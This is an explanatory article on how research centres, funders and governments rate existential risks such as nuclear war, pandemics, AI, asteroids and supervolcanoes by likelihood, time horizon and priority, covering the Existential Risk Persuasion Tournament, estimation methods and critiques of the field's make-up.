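# How research centres and funders rate existential risks by likelihood, date and priority

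## What a priority rating says, and who makes one

An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The usual examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence, asteroid impacts and the largest volcanic eruptions. Over the past two decades, a few university centres, foundations, charities and government offices have rated these threats against one another. They sometimes give a probability, more often use a word such as "high" or "pressing", and sometimes only rank the threats in a list. Governments use these ratings to plan for emergencies, funders use them to choose grants, and some people use them to choose careers.

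A reader may learn very little from the announcement of a priority rating. On 12 February 2017 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, posted a short notice about the ten biggest threats facing civilisation. The notice, *Apocalypse, now?* (Benson, 2017), reports that the centre had outlined the threats and how likely they were to happen "in our lifetime", and describes the team as a mix of academics, lawyers and philosophers. It gives no probability, level or date for any threat, and does not explain how anyone reached a judgement.

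### The terms

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as any threat of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. A war whose survivors never rebuilt civilisation would meet this definition, but not the one in the US Code's *Domestic Security* title, which covers only outcomes that would result in human extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that extinction alone is an awkward test, because humanity must go extinct some day, if only in the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is going extinct early.

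Global catastrophic risk is the looser term, for a worldwide disaster that humanity might well survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of the field, *Extinction of the human species*, found no single crisp definition and recorded two rival thresholds. One is ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage; the other is the death of a tenth of the world's population. The influenza of 1918, which killed between 17 million and 100 million people, meets only the lower threshold. A tenth of today's population is more than 800 million people, roughly eighty times the lower death toll, so two raters who agreed about everything to do with pandemics could still report very different chances of a "global catastrophe". In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study that the research organisation RAND made for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) observe that cancer kills about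 ten million people every year, and conclude that people who use the lower threshold must have a new and sudden event in mind.

A probability means little without a time horizon, the period it covers. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about one in six over the coming century. He offered the figure only as the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh treats it as partly guesswork. If the yearly chance were a constant *h*, the chance over *n* years would be 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. One in six over a century would then be about 0.18% a year, a little under 1% over five years and 5% over thirty. The same estimate can therefore sound more or less reassuring depending on the horizon. "Our lifetime" is a poor horizon because it means eighty years or so for a newborn and perhaps twenty for a pensioner.

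Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on present evidence, not an observed frequency. He gives the example of a cave that may or may not house a hungry lion. The cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether a lion is inside, even if it turns out to be empty.

Ratings also differ in the arithmetic they allow. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed the best-known classification of scales, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, and a later version of his table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reprints, has a homely example for each type:

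- An ordinal scale gives an order and no distances. A mineral of hardness 8 scratches one of hardness 4, but it need not be twice as hard.
- An interval scale has equal steps and no true zero. The gap from 10 to 20 °C equals the gap from 20 to 30 °C, yet 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C.
- A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so a six-metre rope is twice as long as a three-metre one.

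Probabilities belong on a ratio scale, calendar years on an interval scale, and labels such as "very high" on an ordinal scale. Converting labels to numbers causes problems when people forget that the numbers came from labels. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials score likelihood from 1 to 5. A score of 2 stands for a chance of 0.2–1% and a score of 4 for 5–25%, so doubling the score from 2 to 4 multiplies the chance by 25.

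### One label, three questions

A rater who marks a threat "very high" may mean that it is very dangerous (a judgement of risk level), that it is close (a claim about its date), or that people ought to do far more about it (a claim about its priority). Bostrom judges risk level by the number of people at risk, how badly the event would affect them, and how probable it is. Danger is only one input to priority. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, recommends looking for problems that are big but also solvable and neglected, because an extra person can achieve the most on those.

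Supervolcanoes and large asteroids show how much the answers can differ. The intervals and the entries on prevention below come from Willis and colleagues. The thirty-year chances are calculated here from those intervals, to match the period Congress set for their study.

| | Supereruption | Impact of an asteroid about 3 km across |
|---|---|---|
| Average interval | about 15,000 years | about 10 million years |
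| Chance within 30 years | about 0.2% | about 0.0003% |
| Ways to prevent it | no credible option known | experimental deflection or disruption in space, given early detection |

The eruption is more than 600 times as likely as the asteroid impact. A funder who wanted to prevent one of the two would still choose the impact, because nobody knows a credible way to stop an eruption.

The table makes the comparison look more precise than it is. For eruptions as large as Toba, 74,000 years ago, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an interval of 60,000 to 6 million years, and at the long end of that range eruptions lose most of their lead in likelihood over asteroid impacts. The harms also differ. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could end the human species, whereas a large enough impact might. But astronomers have already worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, so further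 spending on asteroids may achieve less than it once did. Willis and colleagues call the monitoring of supervolcanoes inadequate and list warnings, evacuation and recovery planning as ways to limit the damage. A sensible person could give either risk priority, but could not justify the choice from the likelihoods alone.

Neither interval gives a date, because an average of one eruption every 15,000 years does not make the next one due at any particular time. Astronomers can track an asteroid to find out whether it will hit Earth within the next century, but volcanologists have no comparable method.

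Bostrom gives an argument for basing priority mostly on the size of the harm. He supposes that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future human lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10^16 × 10^−8, or a hundred million lives, in expectation. If that is right, a low probability is a weak reason for a low priority. The argument assumes that future lives count as much as present ones. Critics whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites reply that attention to hypothetical people draws concern away from people whom catastrophes already harm, especially marginalised and indigenous peoples. Even someone who accepts the assumption still has to find work that would reduce the risk by that much, and knowing the size of the harm does not help with that.

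### Who rates, and for what

Academic centres rate threats mainly to decide what to study and what to tell policymakers. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up CSER in 2012. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, less than a year and a half before the notice about the ten threats. CSER's *About us* lists its research areas (biological risks, environmental risks, artificial intelligence and the management of extreme technological risk in general) but does not rank them. The centre now belongs to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and the political scientist S. M. Amadae has directed it since March 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sonja Amadae* profile.

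People around the centre stressed different dangers in 2026. In May, Amadae warned in the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* of a new nuclear arms race, as the centre released an open textbook on the subject. When Physics Today (2026) asked Rees for his worst nightmare, he named an engineered pandemic or the breakdown of the networks that carry electricity and the internet. He reasoned that outsiders can detect someone building a nuclear weapon, while a lone person in a laboratory can create a pathogen. His reasoning concerns control as much as likelihood, so he and Amadae do not necessarily disagree about how likely each danger is.

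Oxford's counterpart, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom founded it in 2005, and its books include Ord's *The Precipice*, the source of the one-in-six figure. By the institute's own account, the university's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. People still quote the institute's estimates, but no institution is left to revise them.

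Foundations rate threats to direct money or public attention. Coefficient Giving rates them as possible fields for grants. It published a comparison sheet of global catastrophic risks in 2015, when it was called Open Philanthropy. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body, aims to draw public and political attention to them. Its director opened the foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) with the lessons of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has chapters on the stability of the Earth system, climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids, but none on pandemics.

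80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, ranks problems by how much good one more worker could do. In its 2026 *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, it puts risks from advanced AI first, arguing that AI could do its damage soon, that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing the risks, and that AI may affect every other problem on the list. Willis and colleagues, who had to describe risk rather than recommend careers, called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain and gave no figure. The two assessments are compatible, because a threat can deserve more workers even if nobody can say how probable it is.

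Governments rate threats to prepare for them. A US law of December 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on global catastrophic risk within a year and every ten years after that, so the next report is due at the end of 2033. RAND's 2024 study, written to help meet that requirement, covers six threats and does not rank them. The British government updates its ratings much more often. Its *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of a confidential assessment and rates 95 entries for people who plan for emergencies in Britain. The top impact score, 5 or "catastrophic", therefore applies to a national emergency, so a failure of the drinking-water supply gets the same score as a pandemic.

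### What a reader needs

The 2017 notice does not describe each event. Its title mentions asteroids, but the chance of a strike depends on the asteroid's size. Willis and colleagues estimate that impacts that could devastate a city happen about once a century, and impacts that could devastate the globe once in ten million years. Over a lifetime of eighty years, the chance is a little better than even for the first kind and about 1 in 125,000 for the second. Readers also need the time horizon in years and the probability, or at least the probability range, behind each label. If the rater has no basis for a probability, saying so is more useful than a word like "medium". RAND's researchers note the quality of the evidence for each threat.

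A priority rating depends on how problems are grouped and who judges them. 80,000 Hours stopped listing nuclear weapons as a separate problem in June 2025 because it had folded them into the problem of war between great powers, as its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) explains. The change therefore doesn't mean that the danger had fallen. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, quotes the charity as saying that it surveys subject experts, as well as general advisers who share its values. That is reasonable for an adviser with a declared outlook, but readers with other values have reason to give the result less weight.

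The British register comes closest to meeting these needs. The UK government publishes the percentage band for each score and the time horizon, which is five years for most risks and two for malicious acts because those threats change faster. Officials rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version excluding the most extreme possibilities, and panels from industry, charities and universities challenge the results. Slow-moving dangers such as climate change and the wider effects of AI go into a separate analysis, and some highly sensitive risks are left out of the public version, so a threat's absence from the register does not mean it was rated low.

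## Choosing the threats and the people who rate them

An organisation rating threats must first decide which ones to list, how to word each entry and whom to ask. These choices can change the order of the threats as much as new evidence would. The best data on their effect come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which forecasters judged several threats at two levels of harm.

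### How much harm counts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the XPT, recruited experts on the threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of each outcome by 2100. The AI figures come from Hadshar's write-up with the institute, and the nuclear figures come from the companion post *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

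| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 4% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, experts in the field | 8% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, experts in the field | 0.55% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. A rater who relied on them could therefore put either threat first by choosing the threshold. Their estimate of extinction risk was about 18% of their estimate of catastrophe risk for AI and under 2% for nuclear weapons, so they apparently expected some people to survive even a catastrophic nuclear war. The experts put AI first at both thresholds, but that comparison is weaker because AI specialists estimated the risk from AI and nuclear specialists estimated the risk from nuclear weapons.

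The order of natural and engineered pathogens also depends on the outcome being rated. Superforecasters thought natural pathogens were more likely than engineered ones to cause a catastrophe (1% against 0.8%), but less likely to cause extinction (0.0018% against 0.01%). Because of the five-year limit, a famine that killed a tenth of humanity over twenty years would probably not count as a catastrophe.

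Some thresholds do not depend on deaths. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014), written when the funder now called Coefficient Giving was choosing its fields, included anything that could worsen humanity's very long-term course, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. Bostrom's threshold includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that this puts extinction by nuclear war in the same class as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. They also ask how large a loss of "potential" must be, and how likely to be permanent, to qualify, which the usual definitions do not specify.

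Raters have good reason to prefer a threshold in deaths, because they can at least check that they mean the same event. But a death count leaves out a permanent worldwide tyranny, which many people would want on the list.

### Drawing up the entries

The way a list divides threats into entries can change their ranking. Suppose a hypothetical list puts pandemics first at 3% and another threat second at 2.5%. If an editor splits pandemics into natural pandemics at 1% and engineered pandemics at 2%, the other threat moves to first place and pandemics fall to second and third, even though the risks themselves are the same. Someone could therefore demote a threat by splitting its entry, or promote one by merging entries.

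Splitting a threat in this way would have made less difference in the tournament. The superforecasters' two figures for pathogens add up to 1.8%, so AI, at 2.13%, ranks above pathogens whether or not they are merged. But AI's figure is about a fifth higher than the next entry if they are merged, and more than double it if they are split. The pathogen figures were also based on less discussion, because the organisers asked for them only once, in a survey after the main tournament. They had left the questions out of the tournament because their funders feared that the answers might contain dangerous information.

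How broadly to define each threat depends on what the ratings are for. Berger grouped natural pandemics, bioterrorism and risky biotechnology research under "biosecurity" because they made a fairly coherent programme for a funder. Someone drafting rules for laboratories would want them rated separately. A rater can serve both readers by publishing a rating for each part as well as for the whole group.

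Entries can also overlap. Tournament participants who thought that AI might cause a catastrophe listed bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains among the means. A plague designed with an AI system's help could be classed under AI or engineered pathogens, and without a rule for such cases a rater may count it twice or miss it. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field's main texts treat AI as a uniform hazard even though it could cause harm in very different ways.

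An entry may cover a whole class of events or only the cases that observers have not yet ruled out. Berger cites a US estimate of 1 in 700,000 a year, or about 1 in 7,000 a century, for an asteroid impact big enough to be a "possible global catastrophe". By 2014 NASA had tracked 93% of the asteroids of that size and found none on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries. That leaves the risk from the other 7%, which is 7% of 1 in 7,000, or about 1 in 100,000. The 1 in 7,000 figure is the long-run rate of such impacts, while 1 in 100,000 is the figure to use for the coming century. Berger thought comets, which are much harder to detect, posed about as much risk as the untracked asteroids, so an entry for "impacts" might deserve twice the figure of an entry for "asteroids".

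Raters must also decide whether to assume that people will act to prevent the harm. A forecast of what will happen includes the preventive action people are likely to take. Some participants who gave low figures for AI cited the growth of safety research and future regulation. Someone rating the threat as if nobody acted against it would have to leave these out. If a threat rates low only because of a prevention programme, the low rating doesn't justify cutting the programme.

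The tournament's surveys give a hint of how much this can matter. The organisers asked participants to divide $50 billion among the threats in a world where nobody was spending money to avoid catastrophe. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons and the second most to AI. When the same people had to add $10,000 or a hundred researchers to existing efforts, AI came first. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. The evidence is imperfect because the sums differed so much, and because AI had also come first on the $50 billion question in the survey before the tournament.

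Assumptions about technology have a similar effect. Superforecasters who answered the later survey gave a median chance of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. The median rose to 1% when they had to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070.

Leaving out threats that nobody has thought of amounts to rating them at zero, yet Berger notes that some of the most dangerous technologies may not exist yet. One remedy is to ask for the total risk separately and compare it with the sum of the individual risks. The tournament's organisers asked for a total, and the comparison for superforecasters follows.

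| Chance by 2100 | Sum of the named threats | Total, asked separately | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 7.98% | 9.05% | 1.07% |
| Extinction | 0.47% | 1% | 0.53% |

The named threats are pathogens, AI, nuclear weapons and causes outside human control. More than half of the extinction risk these forecasters estimated comes from none of them, and an entry for "anything else" would rank above AI. Part of this remainder may be an artefact, because medians do not add up as averages do and the pathogen figures came from a different survey. Even so, a list of only the named threats would leave out much of what the forecasters feared.

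The age of our species puts a rough upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural threats, known or unknown. Berger reasons that if humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the true rate is probably lower. He cautions that this answer may be biased, because only a species that survived could make the calculation. The argument can't be used to estimate the risk from new technologies, because they have almost no history.

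### Threats that act through other threats

A list of separate hazards suits events with a clear beginning and a single cause, such as an asteroid impact. Climate change has neither, and much of its death toll might come from failed harvests and wars. A rater who counts those deaths under "famine" and "war" will count few under climate change.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a nuclear war is 2%, but would be 1.5% in a stable climate, and that climate change has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe directly. The list shows war at 2% and climate change at 0.1%, but stabilising the climate would remove 0.6 percentage points of risk, six times its listed figure. Adding the extra half point of war risk to the climate entry while leaving war at 2% would count it twice.

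Cremer and Kemp conclude that the right question about climate change is how much it raises the overall chance of extinction, given how fragile or resilient societies are at the time, rather than whether it is an existential risk. Ord separates direct risks from "risk factors", which make other catastrophes more likely, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone understands society well enough to make that distinction. One of their examples is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying may pose no direct threat of global catastrophe, but if a war or a huge eruption stopped it for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive within a short time. Rating spraying and war as separate risks would leave out this danger.

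Food failure is hard to place on a list of threats because several other hazards, including volcanic winters and crop diseases, would kill people by causing it. Listing it alongside those hazards counts the same deaths twice, but leaving it out obscures that one remedy, such as an alternative food source, could help against all of them.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow an alternative from the study of disasters:

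risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, the vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and the exposure is the point where the two meet. An earthquake is a hazard. It becomes a risk only where buildings or institutions would fail in a quake of that size (vulnerability) and stand in an earthquake zone (exposure). Liu and his co-authors call the slow collapses that can follow from weakness "boring apocalypses" and think they may prove more common than the spectacular kind. They sort vulnerabilities by origin:

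- Some come with being human, such as the need for a steady supply of food, water and air.
- Some exist because nobody has acted. The world has no warning system for supervolcanoes.
- Some are by-products of what people do. Farmers everywhere grow the same few staple crops, so one engineered disease could do enormous damage.
- Governments keep some on purpose. A nuclear force that launches on warning is more prone to accidents, but its owners accept this for the sake of readiness and deterrence.

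Law and policy can do almost nothing about the first kind and progressively more about the others. A rater who starts from vulnerabilities will therefore find work that a list of hazards hides, such as diversifying the food supply.

The method is less useful for ranking threats. Vulnerability has no unit of measurement, and multiplying ordinal scores from 1 to 5 would wrongly assume that a 4 is twice as much as a 2. Hazard, vulnerability and exposure also depend on one another. Liu and colleagues attach no probabilities to their examples. They also accept that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made Earth's whole neighbourhood uninhabitable.

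Cremer and Kemp follow climate scientists in adding a fourth factor, the harm that the response itself might do. Liu and colleagues describe one such case, AI surveillance, which could catch someone engineering a pandemic but could also help a totalitarian state find its opponents, or weaken deterrence by exposing hidden nuclear weapons. This danger has no obvious place on a list of hazards. A workable compromise is to keep the hazards as rows and note beside each one the weaknesses it shares with other hazards and the side effects of the main remedies.

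### Who does the rating

Few people compare these threats with one another, and in 2014 many of those who did knew each other. Berger reported that most of the people his team could find who thought broadly about global catastrophic risks and compared them had connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. He added that his own organisation, now Coefficient Giving, also had strong ties to the movement. His account is twelve years old and based on impressions rather than a survey.

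The 2022 tournament drew on a similar pool. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's report, as quoted in a reader's comment under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median expert put the total chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely changed either group's forecasts.

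The evidence doesn't establish that the movement explains the sixfold difference over extinction. The groups also differed in what they knew and in who stayed to the end. According to another comment under the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. People who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons as well, so part of the difference may come from general outlook. A difference in outlook alone would raise or lower the figures for every threat together and leave their order unchanged. But the groups disagreed most about AI, and replacing the superforecasters with the experts moves AI from second place to first as a cause of catastrophe.

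Cremer and Kemp argue that the make-up of the field distorts its judgements. Both were insiders when they first posted the paper in December 2021, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at CSER. In their account, the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that joins three beliefs: that humans should be free to become something better through technology, that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that effects on the far future often matter most. Few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes the second belief. The main research centres cluster around Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco.

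Critics grant that an unusual belief may still be true, but they object that raters' values influence the ratings without anyone declaring them. For example, someone who regards stalled technology as a catastrophe will see a long ban on advanced AI as a danger, while someone who doesn't may see it as the obvious safeguard.

They therefore criticise researchers for studying hazards one at a time, treating new technology as unstoppable, and relying on calculations like Bostrom's even where the probabilities are tiny and uncertain. They also think the field favours threats about which little is known, because nobody can rule out a speculative story about AI, while data limit what anyone can claim about the climate. They want researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions, learn from climate science and disaster studies, recruit people with different values, and put policy proposals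 to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Such progress weakens one reason for discounting the threat from AI, the doubt that very capable systems would come soon, though it doesn't prove that AI will kill anyone.

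In a 2021 post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop the publication of a paper she co-wrote, for fear of offending funders. In the comments, several grantmakers said they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and the philosopher Will MacAskill offered to help fund more of it. A commenter called Rubi thought the paper was poorly argued. Rubi wrote that it covered too much, ignored the case for "differential technological development" (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones), and did not explain how a democratic process would include future generations. The authors replied that they had meant to list open questions, not settle them, and that differential development lacked peer-reviewed support.

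The objection about future generations has force, because an assembly of living citizens leaves out most of the people an extinction would affect, if people who might never be born count as affected. But it applies only to letting assemblies decide, and raters could still declare their values. Defenders of the field can also say that people who care unusually about extinction will naturally be the ones who study it, though readers with other values still have reason to discount their ratings.

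After a workshop in May 2023, eighteen researchers, some of them from the Oxford and Cambridge centres, took up part of the criticism in their *Statement on pluralism in existential risk studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023). They call for more anthropologists, archaeologists and political scientists, and more people from outside the United States and northern Europe. They admit that a more varied field would be slower to agree, including on priorities. One critic answered that praise for diversity means little until its advocates say which kinds they want and how much, since they would clearly not welcome every view. Futerman conceded that it is hard to decide where to draw the line.

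Choosing a panel by track record would be more neutral, but the record so far does not settle much. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. Experts in their own fields and superforecasters had been almost equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear relation to their views of the long-term risks. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, which counts against asking a citizens' assembly for probabilities, but not against asking it which outcomes matter most. Until the record shows whether to believe experts or superforecasters about 2100, a rater who has consulted both should print their figures side by side before trying to combine them.

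## Estimating how likely each threat is

Humanity has never gone extinct, so researchers can't estimate the chance by counting past cases. They work instead from records of smaller disasters, models of how a disaster would unfold, or the judgement of experts and forecasters. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of the sources, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion without citing specific data, models or arguments.

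The three authors graded each method from "very low" to "high" on several criteria, three of which appear here.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use for a small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from past events, and simple models | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium |
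| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium |

The grades are themselves informal judgements, but they suggest why poor estimates are common, since the easiest methods are among the worst at handling uncertainty.

How accurate an estimate must be depends on its use. Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that an insurer needs an actual probability, while a policymaker choosing between two threats may only need to know which is likelier. Groups that want to cooperate may need even less, such as an upper limit they all accept.

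### Counting past events

Researchers estimate the yearly chance of a hazard with a long record by dividing the number of recorded events by the number of years. Rowe and Beard derive such an estimate from a 2004 paper on asteroids, putting the chance of an impact large enough to cause extinction at 1 in 10 million a year, or about 1 in 100,000 a century.

The method is unreliable when the record is short compared with the interval between events. Suppose that asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth each year, and that records go back a hundred years. The chance that the records contain no impact is 0.996^100, or 67%, so a researcher would probably count zero and set the risk too low. It is safer to use an empty record only to rule out high rates. Even at a rate of 3% a year, about 5% of centuries would have no impact, so a century without one is strong evidence only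 against rates higher than that. Beard and colleagues describe a partial remedy from Gordon Woo, who also counts near misses, because asteroids that pass close to Earth help researchers estimate how often one will hit.

The bias that Berger noted, which researchers call the "anthropic shadow", arises because only survivors can read the historical record. Counting near misses does not remove it, and most estimates ignore it. The rate of catastrophes may also have changed. David Manheim, who studied estimates of natural pandemic risk, argues that air travel, crowded cities and factory farming may have made the worst outbreaks more likely than the historical record suggests.

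When only small events have been recorded, some researchers estimate the frequency of large ones by assuming a power law, in which the frequency of events that kill at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^−α. Millett and Snyder-Beattie did this for biological attacks. The result depends heavily on α. As an invented example, suppose attacks that kill at least 100,000 people happen once a decade. If α is 0.5, attacks that kill at least a billion, 10,000 times as many, are 100 times rarer and happen once in 1,000 years. If α is 1, they are 10,000 times rarer and happen once in 100,000 years. Researchers have to estimate α from data on much smaller attacks.

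Specialists can disagree about how likely a threat is even when they have a long record of past events. Existential risk researchers often cite R. W. Decker's estimate of how often supereruptions occur, which many volcanologists consider too pessimistic. J. J. Love compared his own estimate for extreme magnetic storms with another researcher's and concluded that the probability lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

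### Multiplying the steps to a disaster

History offers no count of nuclear wars between two nuclear powers. Analysts therefore break such a war into steps, estimate each one and multiply:

P(disaster) = P(first step) × P(second step, given the first) × …

Martin Hellman used four steps to estimate the chance of a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A fault tree is a more elaborate version of this method. The analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with "and" or "or". If two independent causes have probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance of both ("and") is *pq*, and the chance of at least one ("or") is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). An analyst can also use the tree to find where prevention would do the most good, by lowering one probability and seeing how much the probability of the disaster falls.

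Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used a fault tree to estimate the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Rowe and Beard report the study's 90% range as 0.001% to 7%, which becomes 0.01% to 52% over ten years. They worry that policymakers will take so wide a range as a sign that nobody knows anything, and ignore the risk. They argue that an upper end of 7% is itself a reason to pay attention. The historical record is some evidence against the top of the range. At a steady 7% a year, the chance of avoiding such a war from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 until 2026 would have been about 0.4%. But the rate has surely varied, so the long peace is weaker evidence about the chance in any single year.

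When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of several steps, disagreements about the steps can multiply too. Lipsitch and Inglesby, and separately Ron Fouchier, used the same simple model to estimate the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic through a laboratory infection and a failure of containment. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. If they disagreed equally about the two steps, their estimates for each differed by a factor of more than 3,000.

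Multiplying also gives the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. If a false alarm has a 10% chance and a commander has a 10% chance of misreading it, the product is 1%. But if an international crisis makes both likely at once, the true figure could be much nearer 10%. Bayesian networks can handle this because they let the probability of each event depend on the others. However, they require more judgements. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Beard and colleagues found no one who had applied such a network directly to existential risk by 2020.

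An analyst who multiplies ranges can also exaggerate the uncertainty. If each of four independent steps has a 5% chance of falling below its stated range, the chance that all four do is 1 in 160,000. The product of the four lower limits is therefore far more extreme than the lower limit of a 90% range for their product.

A few philosophers have tried to estimate the risk of human extinction without evidence about particular threats. In one version of the "doomsday argument", the present is a random moment in human history, so there is a 2.5% chance that it falls in the last 2.5%. For a species about 200,000 years old, this gives a 2.5% chance of ending within roughly 5,100 years. Another version gives a 20% chance of ending within a century. Beard and colleagues rate the argument very low for rigour, but think it may help people choose a starting estimate to revise as evidence comes in.

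### Asking people

For threats with no historical record and no good model, researchers mostly ask people for estimates. One person's estimate is weak evidence by itself. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses at the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something close to it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun put the chance at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%.

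Averaging many answers can make an estimate more accurate because random errors tend to cancel. If respondents judge independently, averaging a hundred answers cuts the random error to a tenth. Averaging does not remove errors that all the respondents share, and people who attend the same conferences and read the same books have many errors in common.

The best-known survey of extinction risk has exactly this weakness. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of the Future of Humanity Institute, polled participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. A copy of Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* lists the answers for separate threats:

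| Threat | Chance of causing extinction before 2100 |
|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| All wars | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |

The poll was informal, and its respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. It did not ask about climate change. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and listed several biases that might have affected them. Nanotechnology weapons tied for first place in the 2008 poll, yet nanotechnology was not among the named threats in the 2022 tournament. The poll is a useful record of what one group feared in 2008, but its 19% figure is not a measurement of risk.

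Selection is still a problem when the respondents are experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. A survey taken at a single time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

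The format of the question can matter even more than the choice of respondents. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. People answering in percentages may feel that 1% is already very small. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible because they had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. A commenter replied that even a thousandfold effect would change the debate. Until someone tests the specialists in the same way, there is reason for some suspicion of their small percentages too.

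### Structured elicitation

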